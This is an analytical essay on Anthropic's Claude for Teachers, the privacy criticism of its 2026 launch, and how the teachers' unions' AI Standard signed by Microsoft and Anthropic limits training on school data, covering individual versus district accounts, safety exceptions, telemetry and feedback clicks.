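A class list in a consumer account is also less protected because no school has designated Anthropic as a school official and no DPA applies. Opting out of training would lower the risk that a model memorizes the list, but it would not give the school the direct control over its records that FERPA requires.

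A teacher can also easily use the wrong account. Benjamin Riley, who tested the teacher version for Cognitive Resonance, found that it was "regular ol' Claude" with a ready-made prompt and some connections to outside services. A teacher with both a personal subscription and a verified school account could paste the same class list into either and get much the same reply.

The 2025 change did not affect Anthropic's business or education customers, but it showed that the company was willing to reverse a training default within weeks by revising its own terms. The K-12 Terms give Anthropic a similar power over individual teachers, so a union had good reason to prefer a contract that Anthropic could not revise alone.

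### Criticism of the July launch

Critics focused more on the launch example than on training. In that example, a teacher uploaded a class roster with diagnostic and attendance data. Bent went further than that example in an interview for Chalkbeat's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers* (2026), saying a teacher could pull in a student's past assessments and assignments and have Claude write lesson plans for individual students overnight.

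Joe Phillips, a school district technology leader, blocked the product for his district. In Phillips, in *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District*

One critic admired Anthropic's model and gave the company credit for the training ban, but objected that a district must first decide whether a company should receive student data at all. He argued that teachers are not privacy lawyers, and that a teacher who read that the product was safe with student data and then saw examples that used such data would reasonably conclude that uploading it was allowed.

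Phillips's district treats any upload to an unapproved product like a data breach. Staff have to find out who opened accounts, which students the files concerned, whether the files included special education records, and whether the vendor can prove it deleted them. Even if a teacher uses a free tool for only a few minutes, the district may have to investigate and perhaps write to parents.

Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told Langreo that a company cannot declare itself FERPA-compliant, because the law applies to schools. She added that teachers can very rarely consent to sharing student data with a vendor. Leonie Haimson of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy said in Straight Arrow's *Big tech pitches AI for teacher burnout. Educators call it a Band-Aid* that the district does not control the data when a teacher signs up alone.

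Anthropic's contract supports them, since it bars customers from using student data without legal authority. The launch example therefore encouraged teachers to do something that, for many of them, would have broken the contract.

Haimson's colleague Cassie Creswell objected to removing names as a solution because it placed the burden on teachers and because "it takes so little information to re-identify" someone. Her second point is less persuasive for a column of quiz scores without names, which reveals little, than for a teacher's note about a child's disability and family, which may identify the child to anyone who knows the class. Sparks described how an AI tool might link an essay about a family vacation to a second teacher's request for help writing to a child whose parents were divorcing. She reported that studies have shown models can re-identify people in this way, but none had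 used student data.

The identity checks also drew complaints. Teachers might have to upload a school ID, employment contract or pay stub, and Goodstack, the verification service, could take up to three days to review it. Peggy Reimers, who runs professional development at the Texas educators' association TCEA, applied and failed the check. In *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year, but I Have Questions*, she advised teachers to find out who would receive these documents and when they would be deleted. Phillips saw no need for the checks, since districts already know who their employees are and can confirm it through their login systems.

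Some critics also suspected a sales strategy. Phillips described a familiar pattern in which a company gives teachers free accounts and later tells the district it must buy the enterprise version to oversee them. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's public schools, welcomed the competition Anthropic brought but told Langreo that the company had chosen to "completely skip over the role of district leaders".

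### Anthropic's replies

Bent told Langreo that teachers should always follow district policy and that a version for districts was coming. A company spokesperson told Straight Arrow that Anthropic had consulted teachers and education experts before the launch. The AFT sided with the company and praised the plain-language privacy terms, the limits on training and the decision to exclude students.

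On 21 July, Anthropic updated the launch post to note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in the product. On 28 August, it replaced the examples of student data with de-identified ones and explained that using identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district. On its help page, Anthropic also tells teachers without authorization to leave such information out.

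The correction came six weeks after the launch, around the time many teachers were returning to school. It made the advertising match the contract, but it also narrowed what an unauthorized teacher can do. Bent's example, building lesson plans from one student's past work, is hard to do without data that identifies the student.

The district version, released the same day, addressed more of the criticism. Teachers who join through their district don't have to upload a pay stub, and the district has the proper authority to accept the terms and can see what staff have uploaded. The district version is also free until the end of July 2028, so Phillips's prediction that districts would have to pay for oversight has not come true so far.

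Teachers can still use individual accounts. In a district that has not set up an organization, protecting a class list depends on the teacher reading and following the help page.

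## From the Microsoft deal to Anthropic's signature

When Anthropic opened Claude for Teachers to school districts on 28 August 2026, the unions were about to sign a contract with Microsoft. Anthropic signed its own version that autumn, with the same definitions. Those definitions fit district accounts well, but they don't cover teachers who signed up on their own.

### Microsoft signs first

In its September announcement, AFT traced its demands to its 2024 guidelines, *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools*, which set out nine principles but did not bind any company. A company that signs the Standard accepts its ten principles as contractual duties.

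The drafters seem to have adapted a contract between a school and a vendor. The September text defines the Academy as the signing institution "including its students", although the Academy teaches teachers. The drafters also had more than one company in mind. The text gives an OpenAI service as its example of zero data retention, and its list of parties has seven blank spaces after Microsoft's name.

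AFT said the agreement with Microsoft took "months of intense negotiations". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed electronically on the morning of Labor Day, 7 September, and Randi Weingarten signed for the Academy that afternoon. They announced the agreement in New York two days later with Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president. Smith said the document was 30 pages long but came down to "three words: privacy, safety, and transparency", Gioino reported.

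The preamble calls all the requirements mandatory, but an addendum of company-specific notes exempts two Microsoft tools that coach students in public speaking from Principle 2's list of prohibited data practices, which includes collecting voiceprints. The addendum also records that Microsoft's educational products lack one required certificate, for managing AI systems, which the company hopes to have by the end of 2027. Any company that signs can ask for such notes, so a district should read both the ten principles and any notes on its own vendor.

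Anthropic was still negotiating. It told Sparks that it applauded "all efforts to drive responsible AI use in education" and had been working with the AFT to shape a gold standard, but it did not say whether it would sign. Weingarten told reporters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both "expressed willingness to do this kind of agreement" and that she hoped they would sign soon.

### When Anthropic signed

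The unions announced Anthropic's agreement on Tuesday 10 November, nine weeks after Microsoft signed. Anthropic had probably signed earlier, since the file name of the copy on the AFT's website suggests 22 October.

The agreement's effective date is in some doubt. Under the Anthropic text, the principles apply from the date of signing, but *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) gave the date as 10 November. NJTODAY.NEWS reported that Anthropic had committed to the principles before the announcement formally put them into effect. These accounts would all be right if the contract bound Anthropic to the Academy in October and the company began applying it to districts in November.

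The 19-day difference matters mainly because it determines whether the agreement's two-year term ends in October or November 2028. The Academy and Anthropic must renew it in writing for it to continue after that. Free access to Claude for Teachers ends on 30 July 2028, about three months earlier, so a district may have to decide whether to pay for the product before it knows whether the Standard will still apply.

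OpenAI, the third company funding the Academy, does not appear to have signed. The unions' November announcement, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported it, mentioned OpenAI only as a founding partner of the Academy.

### What the document contains

Anthropic signed a separate document rather than filling in one of the blank spaces in Microsoft's. Anthropic's document is 29 pages, two fewer than Microsoft's, and still has "September 2026, Version 1.0" on its cover. The two match word for word from the preamble through the definitions to the opening of the training ban, except that Anthropic's spells "subprocessors" as one word.

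The missing two pages are probably no loss to schools. The September text spends about that much space on matters that concern only Microsoft, including an explanation of its role as a data processor and the expiry dates of its certificates. The cover of the Anthropic text still promises ten principles. But the companies signed separate documents, so the later clauses may differ, and Microsoft's wording is only a guide to what Anthropic accepted. In the September text, the ten principles cover:

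1. a ban on training with school data, apart from safety and security work
2. limits on what the company may collect
3. the customer's ownership of its data, including control over export, retention and deletion
4. human review of AI decisions, published information about the product's limits, and a ban on companion-style features
5. certifications, notice of breaches, and remedies
6. security, including yearly tests by outsiders
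7. plain-language materials for families
8. accessibility and fairness, including an independent study at the company's expense
9. control over new features, and the freedom to switch vendors
10. duties that continue after the contract ends

The general terms that follow apply the law of the state where the Academy is located, New York, and let the company leave on 60 days' notice. The first of four addenda records how the Academy itself will use the product. The others contain technical minimums such as encryption standards, the notes on each company, and a 25-item checklist for the Academy to complete before it starts using a product.

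### Automatic coverage or opting in

The AFT said that the Standard automatically applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). But under the Anthropic text, the ten principles bind the company only toward customers that have "opted in", and then apply to all the educational products those customers use.

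A district can opt in at any time, and Anthropic must give it a simple way to ask. The company must then "work diligently" to add the terms to that district's agreement. It can do so through an addendum or an existing privacy agreement, and it doesn't have to use the Standard's exact words.

Under the agreement, Anthropic will also make the protections available on request within 90 days of the effective date. The most natural reading is that the offer must be ready by 20 January 2027 if Anthropic signed on 22 October, or by 8 February if the agreement began on 10 November. Anthropic does not promise each district an answer within 90 days of asking, and the duty to work diligently has no deadline.

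Accounts of Microsoft's deal conflicted in the same way. According to Gioino, Smith said the protections would take effect for every district on 1 November, even if the district did nothing. But in its fact sheet on the National Academy for AI Instruction's Standard, Microsoft said only that districts "can add them" to their agreements from that date, without renegotiating or renewing. Both statements can be true if Microsoft applies the Standard to every district's data but only some districts can enforce it. The September text supports this reading, because it lets a customer enforce the protections once its agreement includes them. A district that did nothing might benefit while Microsoft followed the Standard, but could not sue under it if Microsoft stopped.

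The AFT makes a stronger claim about the Anthropic deal, saying that the standards are enforceable in thousands of schools without districts having to do anything. Sparks (2026), in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude*, described it more cautiously as a deal that "will allow districts more contract protections".

The union could still be right, because Anthropic is free to offer more than the text requires. The simplest way would be to write the protections into its own terms for schools, which every district accepts when it joins. By late November, the company's DPA had gained rules that resemble parts of the Standard, though far from all of it. Public districts that joined before this change have an August addendum under which Anthropic needs a customer's agreement to make material changes before renewal, so even a welcome change may require the district to accept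 it.

A union's press release does not amend a contract between Anthropic and a school district. A district that wants to be sure of the protections should ask Anthropic to put them in the contract. Asking carries little risk, since under Microsoft's version, making the protections available places no new obligations on the customer.

### A district organization

Whether a district can opt in depends on two definitions. An EDU Customer is an educational entity in the United States that licenses a company's educational products. An educational product is a generative AI service or feature that the company designs and markets primarily for students, educators and administrators, and that people log in to use under an agreement between the educational entity and the company.

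Suppose the sixth-grade teacher with the class list works in a district that has set up a Claude for Teachers organization. The district has accepted Anthropic's terms, the teacher signs in with a district login, and Anthropic markets the product to educators. The district pays nothing, but the definition requires only a license. This case meets both definitions and is the one the AFT described, so the only doubt is whether the district still has to opt in.

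The definitions are broader than the AFT's announcement. They do not distinguish public from private schools, so a private school with its own organization could ask for the same protections, although the August addendum leaves it out. They also do not mention grade levels, so a college that licensed an educational version of Claude could argue that it is an EDU Customer, despite the word "schools" in the Standard's title.

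### A teacher who signed up alone

If the same teacher has an individual account, the case is much weaker. Anthropic describes these accounts as a free team plan, but the teacher accepted the terms personally, and a teacher is not an educational entity. Without an agreement between the company and a school or district, the teacher's version of Claude does not count as an educational product under the Standard. The teacher's data is therefore not Covered Data, which includes educators' data only when they are using an educational product.

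The software may be identical to what a colleague in the next district uses. The teacher could point to the Standard's guiding principle, "When in doubt, protect the students, families, and educators", but that helps only where the wording is unclear, and here it is fairly clear. A teacher could also argue that signing up with a school email address counts as acting for the school. But few teachers are authorized to sign contracts for their employer, and the AFT spoke only of agreements with districts.

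Such a teacher still has the promises Anthropic made in July, including the ban on model training, but has no protection against Anthropic changing them. Individual teachers need that protection more than districts do, because Anthropic can revise teachers' terms on 30 days' notice.

The Standard can cover teachers in two ways. If the district sets up an organization, Anthropic moves their accounts into it, and the district's agreement then applies. Teachers can also be covered through the Academy, which counts as an EDU Customer when it licenses a product itself. A teacher could therefore be covered when using Claude through an Academy account during a course, but not when using a personal account at home.

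### Claude Code and Cowork

Claude for Teachers includes Claude Code and Cowork, and EdSurge's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Teachers* reported that teachers could use them to write software and analyze class data. Suppose the teacher, now in a district organization, has Cowork read a folder of quizzes every afternoon. The agreement is with the district, but Cowork may not count as an educational product, because the definition excludes general-purpose products for "productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud, development, or workplace-assistance", even if schools license them.

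That list suits Microsoft, which sells schools office software, a search engine and cloud services alongside its classroom products. The list separates the products a district buys for teaching from those any office would buy. Anthropic accepted the same wording, but in Claude for Teachers it divides a single product, because Claude Code is a development tool and Cowork looks like workplace assistance. Anthropic also sells both to customers outside education.

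The argument for covering them is that the definition includes "features" as well as services, and Anthropic offers these two as features of a product for teachers, with classroom examples. The exclusion also cannot apply to everything built on general-purpose technology, because that would exclude all of Claude for Teachers, which is largely the ordinary, general-purpose Claude with teaching materials added. It makes more sense to look at what Anthropic packages and markets to schools. On that reading, Cowork inside a district's teacher account is covered. The guiding principle about protecting students also supports covering it, because the wording is open to doubt.

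This is probably the better reading, but Anthropic would have a reasonable argument against it. A district can avoid the dispute by naming both tools when it adds the Standard to its agreement, or by switching them off until it has an answer. A teacher who runs Cowork from an individual account also has the earlier problem that no educational entity holds the agreement.

The definitions also exclude Claude when it runs inside another company's product. A district that buys MagicSchool has its agreement with MagicSchool, so the tool does not count as one of Anthropic's educational products, even though Anthropic signed the AFT agreement. In April, Fairplay's coalition had cited MagicSchool as an example of how Claude reaches children whom Anthropic does not accept as users.

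### Free access and the question of an exchange

The dates don't support the idea that Anthropic gave teachers free software in direct exchange for the unions' approval. Free access began on 14 July, at least three months before Anthropic signed, and was open to every verified educator in US K-12 schools, whether or not they belonged to the AFT.

Anthropic quoted Weingarten in its July launch post, so it had her public support before the union had a signed contract. A post on the National Education Policy Center's website mocked her for that support. The writer claimed to be heartened that Weingarten had taken "a strong stand" against Anthropic's push into education, then added "Just kidding!" The criticism was fair in July, when Weingarten was vouching for a standard that nobody had signed. It is weaker now that Anthropic has signed it, though there is no evidence that her support in July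 was a condition of the later contract.

In the older exchange, as Fortune (2025) described it, the companies paid for teacher training through the Academy and got a chance to make inroads into schools. Anthropic announced the smallest contribution of the three companies, but the Academy now also decides who has met the Standard, which its preamble calls "a seal of excellence". Anthropic therefore helps fund the body that awards it the seal, which is a conflict of interest even if the money bought no favorable clause.

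The unions did not sell their endorsement for a fee in the contract, at least in Microsoft's version. The September text contains no payment to the Academy and no promise that the Academy will buy or recommend the company's products. Under its terms, Microsoft can receive recognition under the Standard and the chance to supply the Academy. Vendors that cannot meet the requirements cannot become suppliers.

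### What each side gave and gained

By signing the Standard, Anthropic gave up some freedom to change its policy on training. In July it had promised, in terms it wrote itself, not to train on teachers' conversations. Under the Standard it has made a wider promise to an outside body, and it cannot withdraw the ban just by revising a web page. If the later clauses Anthropic signed match Microsoft's, it must also pay for independent research into how well AI products in schools work for different groups of students, and it may not choose the researchers or influence their findings.

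Other parts of the Standard are probably less of a burden for Anthropic than for Microsoft. Many of the rules concern students as users, such as parental consent for children under 13 and stricter settings for younger grades. Microsoft makes products that students use, whereas Claude for Teachers is not open to students. Those rules would matter to Anthropic if it launched a student version while the agreement was in force.

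In return, Anthropic gained an answer to the criticism of its July launch, and some protection if districts followed the AFT's call to shut out vendors that refused to sign. Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said the company's work with teachers "is only possible if teachers, students and school systems trust us", NJTODAY.NEWS reported.

The unions' main gain was a second signature. Weingarten had said in September that she wanted the Standard to become "an industry standard", and the unions could hardly have claimed that with Microsoft alone. Anthropic's signature also puts more pressure on OpenAI, now the only one of the Academy's three corporate funders that does not appear to have signed. Mulgrew said the unions were trying to hold AI companies accountable because the federal government had not stepped in, and that he was heartened that Anthropic valued student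 privacy.

The AFT also gained some legal protection, a sensible precaution for a union that puts its name to other companies' software. Microsoft agreed in September to defend the union and the Academy if a school or one of its users sued them over a Microsoft educational product, and to pay any damages a court awarded.

The unions gave less, lending Anthropic their names without promising to stop campaigning for stricter rules. In November Weingarten still wanted the Standard written into law, and said the unions had reached the agreement "in the almost total absence of federal and state AI regulation". She also called the contract a way to build a world in which technology "can never replace human judgment, relationships or responsibility". The September text leaves part of that work to the Academy, committing it to teach educators that they cannot use AI for certain purposes, including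 automated discipline, grading without human review, and automated placement decisions such as ability grouping. The sixth-grade teacher who asked Claude to sort a class into three reading groups came close to automated placement, and would need to review the groups before using them.

Kelly said Anthropic would honor the agreements and build on them in its education work worldwide. The worldwide extension is only an intention for now, because the Standard defines an EDU Customer as an educational entity located in the United States.

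## Whether school data may train Claude

Once a district has added the Standard to its agreement, Anthropic may not train Claude or any other AI model on what the district's staff type, what they upload or what Claude writes back, even after removing the names. As an exception, the company may use some of that data to detect harm and security threats. The Standard does not cover teachers with individual accounts, who have only the shorter ban in the K-12 Terms.

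Principle 1 contains the rules on training with school data. The September text contains the conditions for the safety exception and the rules on older data and on the period after the contract ends, but Anthropic may have accepted different wording.

### Training, benchmarking and "any AI model"

The Anthropic text counts any use of data to alter a model's "behaviors" as training, which makes the definition much broader. A company can change how Claude acts without changing its weights, by rewriting the instructions the model reads before each conversation. Suppose Anthropic studied teachers' chats, found that Claude made texts for struggling readers too childish, and rewrote the instructions to correct this. Few engineers would call that training, but it meets the definition because it uses school data to alter a model's behavior.

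Taken literally, the definition is too broad. A teacher's prompt changes what Claude does in that conversation, and a memory file changes what it does in the next one. The drafters can't have meant to forbid either, because they allowed memory files and, in the September text, let a product use them to serve the person the files are about. A workable test is whether the data changes the model for anyone else.

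The ban lists more activities than the definition does. Anthropic "absolutely may not" use Covered Data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". Benchmarking means giving a model a set of tasks and scoring the results. It doesn't change the model, so a ban on training alone would allow it. But developers rely heavily on test scores when they decide which version of a model to release and what to work on next, and a few thousand real requests from teachers would make an excellent test for the next Claude. The Standard prevents Anthropic from keeping such a test and adjusting each new model until it scores well, even if it never trains on the requests themselves.

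"Any AI model" includes models other than Claude, such as a small one that sorts incoming requests. The ban also covers Claude's responses. Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so a ban covering only prompts and files would have let Anthropic train a later Claude on the three adapted texts that the current one produced from the sixth-grade teacher's class list.

Principle 1 covers only AI models, so it would not apply if Anthropic read teachers' chats to improve its product in other ways, such as deciding where to put the upload button. Principle 3 of the September text covers that case by barring the use of Covered Data for product development, research or anything else beyond delivering the service. Anthropic probably accepted something similar, since Modan reported that its agreement limits the company to using student and educator information for authorized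 educational purposes.

### De-identified and synthetic data

Under the Anthropic text, removing the names from a class list does not make it available for training. A company might argue that it does, because Student Data has to relate to an identifiable student. But the ban expressly extends to de-identified, aggregated and transformed data derived from Covered Data, with the comment that "De-identification is not a loophole". The list is also still Covered Data if the sixth-grade teacher deletes the names before uploading it, because it comes from an educator.

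The ban is stricter than privacy alone requires. Suppose Anthropic counted how often, across thousands of classrooms, Claude wrote a wrong answer key for a fractions quiz. The count would identify nobody, and using it to make Claude more accurate would help teachers, but the ban still covers it. However, the ban spares districts from having to judge whether a vendor has removed identifying details well enough, which few have the staff to do. It also helps teachers who object to a company profiting from their lesson plans, since removing their names wouldn't address that objection.

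The Standard still lets Anthropic train on synthetic school data, which is invented to simulate real patterns or situations. For example, Anthropic may have Claude invent 25 sixth graders with quiz scores and train a later model to sort them into groups. But it may not use Covered Data to create, seed or tune the synthetic data, and nobody should reasonably be able to work back from the synthetic data to the originals. Seeding would include showing Claude or another generator a few real class lists to imitate. Tuning would include adjusting the generator until its invented classes had the same spread of scores as real ones.

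These limits work better for files than for what employees remember. An engineer who reads a teacher's chat while fixing a fault learns what teachers ask for, and may later write practice prompts partly from memory. Those prompts are arguably "created from" Covered Data, though a school could hardly prove it. A careful company would have the prompts written by people who had never seen school data, working from published curricula or interviews with teachers.

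### Telemetry Data

Telemetry Data is outside the main ban but has its own limits. Under the definition in the Anthropic text, a company may connect it to a particular district only for listed purposes such as security, capacity planning and "product improvements". The company may not use the data, directly or indirectly, to train generative models, nor may it use the data for marketing or profiles of individual users. It may train other kinds of model on the data, such as one that forecasts how many servers schools will need.

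Principle 1 allows a company to use de-identified data for telemetry, but this does not undo the rule on such data. Removing the names from a conversation about fractions would not make it telemetry, which is technical data about how software runs. Even if the conversation were telemetry, the company could not train Claude on it.

Indirect training is harder to define. Suppose Anthropic finds in its logs that requests with long spreadsheets fail twice as often as other requests. It may repair the software that reads spreadsheets. If it also trains the next Claude on thousands of made-up spreadsheets, it has used telemetry to choose the training data, though the data contains no telemetry. The company could argue that "product improvements" must include some improvements to Claude, since Claude is most of the product. A stricter reading, which would forbid this training, fits the wording slightly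 better because the ban on generative-model training has no exception for product improvement. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a breach.

### Earlier data, other companies and the end of the contract

The September text makes the ban retroactive, so a company may not train on Covered Data that it already holds. If a district joined Claude for Teachers in August and adopted equivalent terms in January, the ban would also protect its data from the autumn. Retroactivity adds little to the stated terms of Claude for Teachers, because Anthropic has promised since the July launch not to train on these conversations. The clause does not require a company to withdraw a model it has already trained on school data, which matters because removing the data from the model is difficult. It also does not protect chats from a teacher's ordinary Claude account, which is not an educational product.

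The ban also continues indefinitely after the agreement ends. If Anthropic left the Standard in 2028, it still could not train on a class list from 2027, but whether it could train on a list that a teacher uploaded after it left would depend on the district's terms at the time. The K-12 Terms are weaker here because the sections they name as outlasting the contract do not include the one with the training ban. A catch-all clause and the surviving duty of confidentiality would probably preserve most of the protection, and Anthropic must also delete nearly all customer data within 30 days of the contract's end.

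Other companies that handle the data for Anthropic are also barred from training on it. The Anthropic text defines the AI provider to include its subsidiaries, affiliates, contractors and subprocessors (outside firms that process customers' data for it). The September text adds "third-party partners" but excludes models that the user brings in and the company does not provide directly.

Connections to other companies' products are the difficult case. On its help page, Anthropic lists MagicSchool, TeachFX and Canva for Education as partners whose products teachers can connect to Claude. If a teacher sends a class list to one of these companies, Anthropic calls that company a partner, but the teacher chose to connect it and any model it runs is its own. The exclusion probably applies, so the teacher depends on the other company's training terms. A district can check those terms before switching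 on any connections, because they are off by default, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district*.

### When safety work may use school data

The September text allows a company to use Covered Data for safety and security only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The work is reasonably necessary to deal with harm to users or threats to the product's security. The examples include self-harm, child sexual abuse material, grooming, bullying, threats of violence and unauthorized access.
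- The company uses the data only for that purpose, and not for general model training, profiling, advertising or unrelated products.
- It processes no more data than the purpose reasonably requires.
- It deletes or de-identifies the data once neither the purpose nor the law requires keeping it.
- It keeps records that allow others to check all this.

The text requires a narrow reading of the exception, and the company has to prove that it qualifies.

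The first condition is hard to apply to Claude for Teachers because its users are teachers. If a teacher uploads a student's essay that hints at suicide, the student is in danger but is not a user, so a narrow reading might exclude the essay from the exception. The guiding principle about protecting students doesn't resolve this, since scanning the essay protects the student's safety but intrudes on their privacy. The broader reading is more likely because the list of harms includes grooming and bullying, and the drafters are very unlikely to have wanted a company to ignore a child at risk because an adult had uploaded the child's words.

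### Improving a detector without improving Claude

A safety classifier is a model that estimates how likely a message is to belong to some category, such as self-harm. It is often much smaller than Claude and doesn't write replies. To improve a classifier, staff collect messages it missed or wrongly flagged, label them correctly and retrain it. The September text permits this, although it involves training an AI model on school data.

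The wording is less clear where the safety tool is part of Claude. A company may not use Covered Data to train a generative model "except to the limited extent" that it is evaluating or improving a specific safety classifier, safeguard or function. Under the text, safety functions may also be part of a broader model. A company could cite both clauses to argue that it may fine-tune Claude itself on students' messages about self-harm, because the safety function it wants to improve is inside Claude.

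That argument should usually fail because the weights that shape Claude's reply to a student in distress also shape its lesson plans. Ordinary fine-tuning on the student's messages changes those shared weights, so the company would struggle to prove that it had used the data only for safety. Claude might also memorize details from the messages, which are among the most private data a school could hold.

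Some designs keep the two apart. Engineers can leave Claude's weights unchanged and train a small classifier that reads the signals inside Claude while Claude processes a message. Or they can add a small set of weights that run only when the system is checking for harm. Either design could qualify, because the company can identify the part it trained and show that the rest of Claude is unchanged.

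School data could also influence Claude's training indirectly. Suppose Anthropic used the data to improve a self-harm detector, then used the detector to grade Claude's practice replies during training, so that Claude learned to write replies the detector rated as safe. Student data would then have influenced Claude even though no student's message entered its training data. The September text appears to forbid this too. The ban extends to "any derivative" of Covered Data, and the annual statement the Academy can request must confirm that no learnings from such data have passed from safety systems into any other model or product.

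Read strictly, that confirmation would also prevent a company from using the improved detector outside schools, even though a detector trained to recognize how thirteen-year-olds hint at self-harm could help children who use other chatbots. Anthropic would have to maintain a separate version for schools or improve its detectors without school data, and the second may be simpler.

### One roster, five uses

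Suppose the sixth-grade teacher's district has added the Standard, with the September wording on safety, to its agreement. The teacher uploads a roster with quiz scores and asks Claude to divide the class into three groups. The table compares what Anthropic could do with this data under the Standard and under its own K-12 Terms.

| Use of the roster | The Standard | The K-12 Terms |
|---|---|---|
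| Answer the teacher | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune a later Claude | No | No |
| Remove the names, then fine-tune | No | Probably not, but open to argument |
| Improve a self-harm detector | Only with the parts that are necessary, if any | No |
| Analyze a de-identified crash log | Yes, but not to train generative models | Yes, with no specific limit on training |

Answering the teacher doesn't change Claude's weights, so it isn't training. Fine-tuning a later Claude on the roster would violate both sets of terms. The two sets differ once Anthropic removes the names, because the K-12 Terms don't make clear whether a roster without names is still Customer Content.

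Quiz scores are of no use in training a detector for self-harm, so using the roster for that purpose would fail the test of necessity. If the roster also had a notes column, and one note recorded that a girl told the counselor she wanted to disappear, Anthropic could use that note to correct a detector that had missed it. It would have to leave out the scores and the other students' records.

Here the K-12 Terms are stricter, since their ban has no safety exception and forbids training even a detector on the note. A district that adds the Standard could lose this protection by accident. The district could argue that the Standard's safety exception only limits what a company does and grants no new permission. But if the district's addendum overrides the K-12 Terms wherever the two differ, Anthropic could argue that the exception does grant permission. A district that wants to keep the stricter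 rule should say so in the addendum.

Whether a crash log counts as telemetry depends on what it contains. If the upload makes the app fail, a log with an error code, the software version and the file size is telemetry, and engineers may use it to find the fault. But crash logs sometimes capture part of the data that caused the crash, such as the row the software could not read. If that row contains a child's name and score, the log is not telemetry, and Anthropic would have to remove the row before treating the rest as technical data.

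### What the Standard adds to the K-12 Terms

The K-12 Terms incorporate Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which prevail where the two conflict. The *Service Specific Terms* allow training in two situations, and the customer must opt in to either one. A customer can join the Development Partner Program by switching on a setting that lets Anthropic train models on its data. A customer can also use Anthropic's fine-tuning services to adapt a model to its own data for its own use. Neither option appears on the help page for Claude for Teachers, and teachers may have no way to use them. Still, someone who read only the one-sentence ban would not expect these exceptions.

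The Standard makes no exception for consent. If an administrator switched on the Development Partner setting by mistake, Anthropic still could not train on the district's data while the Standard applied. Read literally, the Standard also prevents Anthropic from fine-tuning a private model on the lesson plans a district has stored in Claude, even if the district asks for it and nobody else will use the model. The district can still include the plans in Claude's prompts.

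The Standard also differs from the K-12 Terms by naming benchmarking in its ban. Testing a new model on teachers' requests is not training, so the K-12 Terms do not expressly forbid it. The DPA lets Anthropic process personal data for "verifying or maintaining the quality" of its services, and the company could argue that this covers benchmarking. The confidentiality clause supports the opposite view, because it allows Anthropic to use a customer's content only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. That clause also gives some protection to lesson plans that contain no personal data.

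### When a teacher clicks thumbs-down

A thumbs-down has much the same effect in Anthropic's commercial products as in its consumer accounts. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user clicks either thumb, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic separates the conversation from the user's and customer's IDs and may then use it for research or to train models. The stored copy leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the chat. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* also lists feedback among the exceptions to its promise not to train on commercial customers' chats.

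Neither page mentions Claude for Teachers. But Anthropic describes an individual teacher's account as a free Team plan and a district's as an Enterprise organization, both of which are commercial products. On its help page for teachers, Anthropic promises not to train on inputs or outputs and makes no exception for feedback. Teachers therefore have to guess which page applies when they use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

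The K-12 Terms favor the teacher because the general help pages are not part of the contract. The Terms' feedback clause might help Anthropic, but clicking to send feedback is weak evidence that the teacher meant to give Anthropic a class list.

Under the Standard, the conversation is Covered Data however it reached Anthropic. Separating it from the teacher's ID makes no difference, because the ban includes de-identified data. The thumbs-down click is probably Covered Data as well, since the ban lists "behavioral signals". If so, Anthropic is not allowed even to count these clicks from schools to decide which of two models is better. A teacher's opinion of a lesson plan is hard to describe as technical data, so it would be hard for Anthropic to defend the counts as telemetry for monitoring performance.

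This is an odd result for a teacher who clicks because they want Claude to improve. The teacher can still complain in a survey or interview, because Covered Data includes only what educators own or generate when they use the product. In August, Anthropic announced a pilot evaluation with Detroit's public schools of how Claude for Teachers affects educators' wellbeing and practice. Even if Detroit adopted the Standard, researchers could ask its teachers what Claude gets wrong and pass the answers to developers, as long as the answers did not come from the chats.

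A district can also avoid the problem by turning off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans* explains how owners can do this with the "Rate chats" setting, and district organizations have the standard Enterprise controls. Individual teachers may have the setting too, since Anthropic does not list it among the Team features missing from their accounts. They have more reason than districts to use it, because the Standard does not protect them.

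### Research on how people use Claude

Anthropic also studies what people do with Claude, using a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. According to Anthropic (2026), a researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the study. The tool groups the answers, and the researcher sees only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* adds that the tool sets a minimum group size so that a result can't reveal what one person or a few customers did.

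At least two of Anthropic's published projects left out the kinds of account that schools now have. *Clio* (2024), a paper about the tool, excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers from its results (API customers connect their own software to Claude). In spring 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic stated in an appendix on the pilot that all the conversations came from Free, Pro and Max users. They dated from April and May, before Claude for Teachers existed, but the same limit to those plans would exclude it today. The sample could have included a teacher's chats on a personal plan. Anthropic made these exclusions for particular studies, though, and does not promise in its general explanation of the tool to leave out business customers.

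Sorting conversations into categories does not train a model, so Principle 1 does not forbid it outright. It would forbid using the results to improve Claude, because the ban includes aggregated data. Principle 3 of the September text bars all research with Covered Data. A company bound by that wording could not publish the percentage of teachers' chats that concern lesson planning, however well its tool protected privacy. Unions and school districts might want that evidence, and they could still get it, because a district owns its data under the September text and can export the conversations for its own study, subject to FERPA.

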